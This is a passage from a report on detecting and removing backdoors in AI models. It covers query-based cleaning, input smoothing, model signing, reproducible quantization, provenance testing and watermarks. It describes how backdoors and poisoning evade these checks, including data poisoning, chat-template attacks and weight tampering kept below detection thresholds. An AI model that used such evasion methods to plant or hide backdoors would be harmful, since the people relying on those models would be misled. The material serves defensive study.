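where S runs over all possible groups of inputs. The result covers functions in which every weight w_S is either zero or at least some size τ. Examples include functions that depend on only a few of the inputs, and shallow decision trees.

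The user first queries the suspect model to find out which groups have large weights. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of groups, so a backdoor can't change it. The user then estimates the weights from trusted examples and builds a new model that uses nothing from the suspect model except the list.

The theorem requires the suspect model to be very accurate. For a decision tree of depth at most three, τ is 0.25, so the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)², or about one in 2,300. The guaranteed error rate for the new model is slightly more than four times that limit. Cleaning is useful only if it is faster than training a new model. For somewhat deeper trees, it is much faster than any known way of learning the function from random examples alone.

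The other results are for numerical predictions, and they correct one answer at a time. Suppose the right answer is close to a linear function, which changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To correct the answer for an input x*, the user picks two random points on a line through x*, at distances r and r′ from it, and gets the model's answers a and a′. Extending the line back to x* gives

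(r′a − ra′)/(r′ − r)

The user repeats this with other points and takes the median of the answers, so a few bad ones have little effect. The method needs no trusted examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input values, n.

But extending the line magnifies errors. If the points are at distances 9 and 10, the formula multiplies one answer by 10 and the other by 9, so errors of 0.01 in each can add up to 0.19. To guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one, a model with n input values must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 input values, keeping the final error within 1 requires an original error of at most 1/20,000. An attacker can still shift the answer by up to δ. A second version, for cases where the noise in the true answers is harmless, uses trusted examples to prevent any systematic bias and magnifies errors somewhat less.

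The same approach works for polynomials, which can curve, but the errors grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree d with n input values, they can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring a constant. With 100 input values and degree 3, that factor is more than 700 million.

None of these guarantees covers language models. The proofs assume that all inputs are equally likely, but almost all random strings of words are nonsense. The proofs also rely on a rule that connects the answers to different inputs, such as (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y for addition. No known method splits a request for a computer program into random requests whose answers combine into that program.

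Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can work for every task. If the inputs can follow any distribution, querying a model gives essentially no advantage over learning from random examples, so cleaning takes about as much work as training a new model. They leave open whether reading the weights would help, and whether common real-world tasks have enough structure for other proofs.

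For the tasks the theorems cover, a user can measure the cleaned model's accuracy but can't directly test whether the backdoor is gone. The guarantee that it is gone depends on the assumption about the right answers. The user can sometimes check this assumption with a few examples, but if it is false, the guarantee doesn't hold, even if the model scores well on tests.

### Adding noise to the input

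The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues analyses a defence against triggers that change an input only slightly. It leaves the model alone and blurs its answers. The user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the results:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t)

Here h is the suspect model, t is the noise, and σ is the typical size of the noise added to each input number. Two inputs that differ only slightly now get almost the same answer, because the noisy versions of one largely overlap with those of the other. If the model's answers lie between −1 and 1, then for any inputs x and x′

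|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. This holds for any model, however malicious its maker. The cost is accuracy, since averaging also blurs real differences. If the right answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the input has d numbers, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, assuming that inputs are spread evenly over their possible range.

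Suppose that d is 10,000, L is 0.001, σ is 1 and the model's average error is 0.1. The error could then rise to 0.3, but no change of length 0.065 or less could move the answer by more than 0.25. Protecting against changes ten times as large would require a σ of 10. The limit on the error would then be 2.1, which is too high to rule out any error on a scale from −1 to 1. These are worst cases, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which similar smoothing did little harm to several ordinary networks.

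A user can measure the loss of accuracy on trusted examples and knows from the formula how large a change the defence can absorb. No other method in this section provides both pieces of information for an arbitrary model. But the defence makes the model slower, because estimating the average to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes up to about 740 runs for each input.

The method's weakness is that the user must know how much the trigger might change the input. An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change. The user can add more noise in response, but too much makes the model useless on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest catching larger changes by other means, since such changes may be easier to notice.

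Adding noise to inputs also fails against an attacker who targets particular inputs instead of relying on small changes to inputs. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues gave the example of a tax office whose supplier secretly made the model approve every return from certain people. The supplier can make the model wrong about everything close to those returns without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy, so averaging over nearby inputs gives the same wrong answer.

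The method is hard to apply to text, where a small change can reverse the right answer. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction, so L would be large and the accuracy guarantee would be weak. A trigger can also be a whole sentence or a writing style, and enough noise to hide such a trigger would probably hide the user's request too.

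## Verifying where a model came from

Scanners and cleaning methods mostly work on a finished model whose history is unknown. Knowing a model's history can rule out some kinds of tampering, including kinds that no scanner would detect. But each claim about a model's origin covers only part of its history, and someone could have hidden something in the model during the rest.

| Claim | Evidence | Hidden content it rules out | Hidden content that can remain |
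|---|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged since its release | Hash and signature | Anything added after signing | Anything already there at signing |
| The file comes from given weights by a stated step, such as quantization | Repeating the step | Anything added during the step | Anything in the original weights |
| The model descends from a given model | Similar answers or weights, or a watermark | None | Anything in the ancestor or added since |
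| The developer trained the model as stated | Repeated training, a mathematical proof or trusted hardware | Anything that required different data or a different program | Anything caused by the stated data, or by random numbers that nobody checked |

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, wants people to sign the claims they make about models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) covers claims about a model's file, how it was made, and properties such as its benchmark score. Recipients decide which signers to trust, and can stop trusting one caught lying. This discourages lying, but a signature doesn't prove that the signer's account of a model's training is true. Recipients don't have to rely on the signer for any step they can repeat or check a proof of.

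### How signing works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a digest. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. A payload in the lowest bits of the weights might escape every statistical test, but adding it changes the digest.

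To sign a model, the publisher combines the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the digest from the downloaded file and compare it with the signed digest. A match shows that the file is the one the key's owner signed.

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher signs a list of all the model's files and their digests. Covering every file matters because a backdoor can also be hidden outside the weights. Liu and Tsai cite two attacks from 2026 that use the chat template, a small file that sets out how a conversation is presented to the model. Neither attack changed the weights, so comparing only the weights with a trusted copy would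 miss both.

Publishers can sign models with their own keys or with an open-source system called Sigstore. Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity through an online account, issues a short-lived certificate, and records the signature in a public log. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google has tested automatic signing on its model-sharing site Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each upload under the uploader's identity, so that an impostor cannot pass off a model as Meta's.

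A signature made at upload protects the file only from then on. OpenSSF notes that model-sharing sites don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train. An insider could have altered it between training and upload, so CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication.

Signatures also protect only recipients who check them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers. KServe usually downloads a model from storage at startup without verifying the file. Some publishers had begun signing their models, but operators still had to set up the checks themselves.

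A model can be checked with little delay by hashing it during the download. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes.

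Checking a model once, at download, may not be enough, because someone could alter the file later. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's own models. The paper recommends checking a model each time it is loaded, and presents a program that does this on GPUs up to 269 times as fast as its CPU baseline.

### Why a signed backdoor is still a backdoor

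Software developers often record the hash of each package they depend on. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a matching hash shows only that the package has not changed since the hash was recorded, not that it was ever the right one. Signing helps because the recipient can check that the package came from the expected publisher. But it doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, who can sign a package that contains a backdoor.

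CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but it goes too far in suggesting that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. If someone finds a backdoor in a signed model, the signature is evidence that the backdoor was there when the producer signed. This benefits the recipient, because a producer who signs a model has more to lose by hiding something in it.

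A signature also stops being valid when anyone modifies the model. Spoczynski and Melara note that every round of fine-tuning or quantization requires a new one. The new signature shows who made the modified file, but not that they started from the weights they named or made only the changes they described.

### Repeating the quantization

To confirm that a third party's quantized copy is honest, a verifier can quantize the developer's weights again and compare the results bit for bit. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai published an audit of how often this is possible. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a model, and checked whether each provided:

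- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantization program
- any calibration data, which tells the program which weights it should round most carefully
- the settings and hardware used to build the quantization program.

None of the 198 repositories provided all four. In 148 of them, the weights and any calibration data were available, and only the record of the program and its settings was missing, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Publishers gave the program's version on 19 of the model cards, the pages that describe each model, but none named the compiler or the type of processor.

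An incomplete record does not make a file impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. The results depended on the information they used and the processor they ran the program on:

| Information used | Matches on x86 (most PCs) | Matches on ARM (such as recent Macs) |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, with the published weights and calibration data | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
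| The same, plus the number format of each table of weights | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, with fused arithmetic also switched off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The number formats were missing from the cards because a label such as "Q4_K_M" names only a general recipe. The publisher had kept some tables of weights at a higher precision than the standard recipe uses. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the smallest model's 23 quantized versions from the card alone, but they reproduced all 23 after copying the formats from the published files.

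Fused arithmetic means doing a multiplication and an addition in one step, with one rounding instead of two. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. In two steps, it rounds the product to 5.61 and gets 0.01, while in one step it gets 0.0088. A difference like this can change which of two scale factors the program chooses, which changes the integers stored for that block of weights. The program used fused arithmetic by default on ARM but not on x86.

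Two of the failures on ARM were harmless. In one table of each file, the program had stored blocks of zeros in a different but numerically identical way. The file that failed on both processors came from an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but at most half of the file's tables matched.

They also could not recreate the calibration data. Using the publisher's text, they got values that typically differed from the publisher's by about 0.005 per cent, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tables in the quantized model. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to supply the calibration data itself.

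The trial is encouraging, but the files came from a single publisher who discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai estimate that a verifier who guesses the missing settings could reproduce at least three of the 198 audited files, but nobody has measured how many more would match.

Switching off fused arithmetic would make new files easier to check, and it appears to hardly affect performance. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this the default.

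A perfect match confirms which calibration data the publisher used, but not that the publisher chose them honestly. It also doesn't protect against a quantization-conditioned backdoor in the original weights, because even honest quantization activates it.

### What harmless differences can hide

A verifier who cannot reproduce a file exactly could measure how far it is from their own version and accept small differences. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would let through.

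They first compared untampered 4-bit copies of the same 1.5-billion-weight model, made with different builds of the program. In one comparison, 0.22 per cent of the weights differed, typically by about a hundredth of the standard deviation of the weights in the same table. Changing a stored 4-bit integer by one step typically moved a weight about 20 times as far. A verifier can therefore look for tampering by counting the weights that differ by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

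The honest copies also contained some differences of that size, affecting between 0.018 and 0.19 per cent of the weights depending on which two builds were compared. A verifier who doesn't know which build the publisher used has to allow for the highest figure, so an attacker could make one-step changes at random to almost 0.2 per cent of the weights, or about 2 million in this model, without standing out. If the verifier knew the publisher's build but couldn't recreate it, the limit would be about 200,000.

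An attacker who chooses carefully which weights to change can hide more. For 0.43 per cent of the weights, about 4.7 million, a one-step change was too small to be counted. These changes have the least effect on the model, and Liu and Tsai consider them a minor risk. Very large changes are easier to catch, because moving even one weight to its farthest possible value produced a bigger difference than any between the honest copies.

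Small, targeted changes can still affect a model's output. Liu and Tsai altered only some of the numbers that represent a single word, and this made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change was below the threshold, so none of their statistical tests detected it. The same approach worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. They conclude that a verifier should require an exact match, since any change alters the hash.

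### Checking only part of a file

Repeating the quantization of a large model takes time, so a verifier might want to check only some blocks of weights. Suppose a file has N blocks, someone has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k blocks at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is

1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. With 100 altered blocks among 10,000, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one block is altered, the verifier has to check 9,500 for the same chance, which is almost the whole file.

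The publisher must commit to the whole file before the verifier picks which blocks to check. Otherwise, the publisher could prepare honest versions of only those blocks. To commit using a Merkle tree, the publisher hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one is left, and signs it. The verifier can then confirm that any block belongs to the signed file without downloading the rest.

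For a real model, the savings are small. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. Finding one of 100 altered blocks with 95 per cent probability would take about 810,000 checks and up to 0.65 GB of digests. The verifier would usually also have to download all 14 GB of the original weights to confirm that they are genuine, and could then repeat the whole quantization instead.

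Liu and Tsai propose that independent groups repeat quantizations and publish the results in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, so that not every user has to do this work. If quantizing a model without tampering can produce only one result, a single honest group is enough to expose a tampered file. Ordinary software shows that this can work on a large scale, since more than 96 per cent of the packages in a recent release of the Debian operating system can be rebuilt bit for bit.

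### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat than quantization, because few people publish their exact data and settings. A verifier may still be able to tell which model someone fine-tuned. This is useful if the original has a known backdoor, or if the verifier wants to compare the two models.

A fine-tuned model usually continues to answer many questions as its parent would. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turn this into a test that needs only queries. The tester gives both models the same T random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation such as "To be or not to", and calculates

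μ = (number of prompts on which both models choose the same next token)/T

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester compares the suspect model with several unrelated control models as well. The tester concludes that the suspect and its supposed parent are related only if they agree significantly more often than the suspect does with any control. For example, if the suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 40 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 25 per cent, the gap is about seven standard errors, far too large to be chance.

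The researchers tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. When the test identified a parent, it was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time. It found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parent–child pairs, so a company using it to find every descendant of a compromised model could miss one or two in ten. It could miss more if someone had tried to disguise a model's origin, which the main experiments did not cover. Two models trained on similar data might also look related when they are not.

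A model can have more than one ancestor, for instance if someone fine-tunes a model that was itself fine-tuned. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, describe a method that returns a list of likely ancestors with a statistical guarantee:

1. Measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect model's.
2. Test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, by repeatedly shuffling the measurements among the candidates.
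3. If it is, add that candidate to the list, remove it from the pool and repeat the test on the others.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

At a significance level of 5 per cent, the list should contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95 per cent of the time, provided the tester uses enough prompts. In an experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96 per cent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The benchmark covered 455 models with up to 3 billion weights.

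The guarantee limits how often the method misses an ancestor, but not how often it names an unrelated model. Unrelated models usually differ in how similar they are to the suspect, because some share more of its training data. With enough prompts, those differences could also become statistically significant. The method also cannot name an ancestor that isn't among the candidates.

Casper and colleagues write that tracing the origins of all the models on Hugging Face with existing methods that compare weights would take millions of comparisons. Those methods also focus on models with a single parent, so they do not handle models made by merging several others.

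Knowing which model another was derived from is weak evidence about what is hidden in its weights. The tests check whether two models usually give the same answers, and a fine-tuned model with a backdoor can agree with its parent on ordinary prompts as often as one without a backdoor. Knowing the parent is useful mainly because the verifier can then test for the parent's known faults and compare the two models' weights.

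### Watermarks as evidence of origin

A developer who expects others to modify a model can watermark it before release. Some watermarks depend on the program that generates the text, and Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can switch those off. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but they can still become undetectable after common modifications. No standard test measures how well they survive a series of changes, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning. Even some of the more robust ones are vulnerable to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

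Finding a watermark can therefore be good evidence of a model's origin if the owner fixed the key in advance, but failing to find one shows little. Watermarks are also poor at detecting tampering. A hash detects any change to the file, but a watermark is designed to survive changes, so it could also survive the addition of a payload or a backdoor.

Few developers appear to use provenance techniques. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports of ten of the most popular open-weight model families of 2025, but caution that developers may use techniques they don't report. One of the ten families came from NVIDIA, which was already signing the models in its catalogue.

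Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their undetectable backdoor to prove who trained a model. The developer plants a secret pattern during training and reveals it later. Anyone can then check the claim by giving the model two inputs, one of all zeros and one containing the pattern, and confirming that the outputs are almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a pattern that passes this check.

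This method is stronger than a similarity test because a false claim has almost no chance of succeeding. But adding the pattern to any input leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so a developer who reveals the pattern also gives everyone a working backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would show that the developer knows the pattern without revealing it. The method has the same narrow requirements as the backdoor, so fine-tuning that altered the random first layer would remove the guarantee.

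### Verifying the training itself

Even if a verifier knows who trained a model, they may want evidence of how it was trained. The most direct method is to repeat the training. This requires the data, the program and the random numbers, as well as software that always does its additions in the same order. It also takes about as much computation as the original training, so it is realistic only for small models or short rounds of fine-tuning.

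A zero-knowledge proof could show that a developer followed a stated procedure, such as excluding certain material from the training data, without revealing the data. But Casper and colleagues say such proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the proof has to account for all of them. Casper and colleagues expect the method to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if the proofs come to require less computation.

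Trusted hardware avoids the need to prove every operation. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran on which inputs. Kliukovkin describes Atlas, a research system that uses this hardware and public logs to record every stage of a model's lifecycle. But large models are trained mainly on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those too. Spoczynski and Melara at Intel designed a system for this in 2025, but its hardware attestation depended on an Intel technology that was not yet available.

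The recipient of such a statement has to trust the hardware's maker and the program. Liu and Tsai note that the statement shows an approved program ran on the stated inputs, not that the program does what its users expect. It also doesn't show that the inputs were harmless. According to Spoczynski and Melara, there is still no efficient way to link signed records of training data to the models derived from that data.

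An inspector could miss a backdoor even with a complete and honest record of the training data. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents in the training text of their largest models. If all the documents were of similar length, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

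Verification must also cover how the program drew its random numbers, because a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with those numbers.

### Official guidance and law

Government guidance includes some of these checks. NIST's 2024 advice on developing generative AI securely (SP 800-218A) recommends that organisations verify the integrity and provenance of the models they acquire and scan them for malicious content. Under the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, from January 2025, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release.

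The EU's AI Act is binding and, since August 2025, has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how they trained the model and where the data came from. They must give this documentation to regulators on request, and supply certain information to companies that build on the model. Developers who release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties unless the law classes the model as a systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training data. Many of the models that people download and have to check themselves may therefore lack the full documentation.

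Technical standards do not yet solve this problem for quantized models. Liu and Tsai examined several, including a proposal for recording a model's history that was submitted to an internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Under this proposal, which the IETF has not endorsed, publishers would record hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. But none of the standards Liu and Tsai examined requires publishers to identify the calibration data they used or describe how they built the program, so others may be unable to reproduce the file even if the publisher complies fully.
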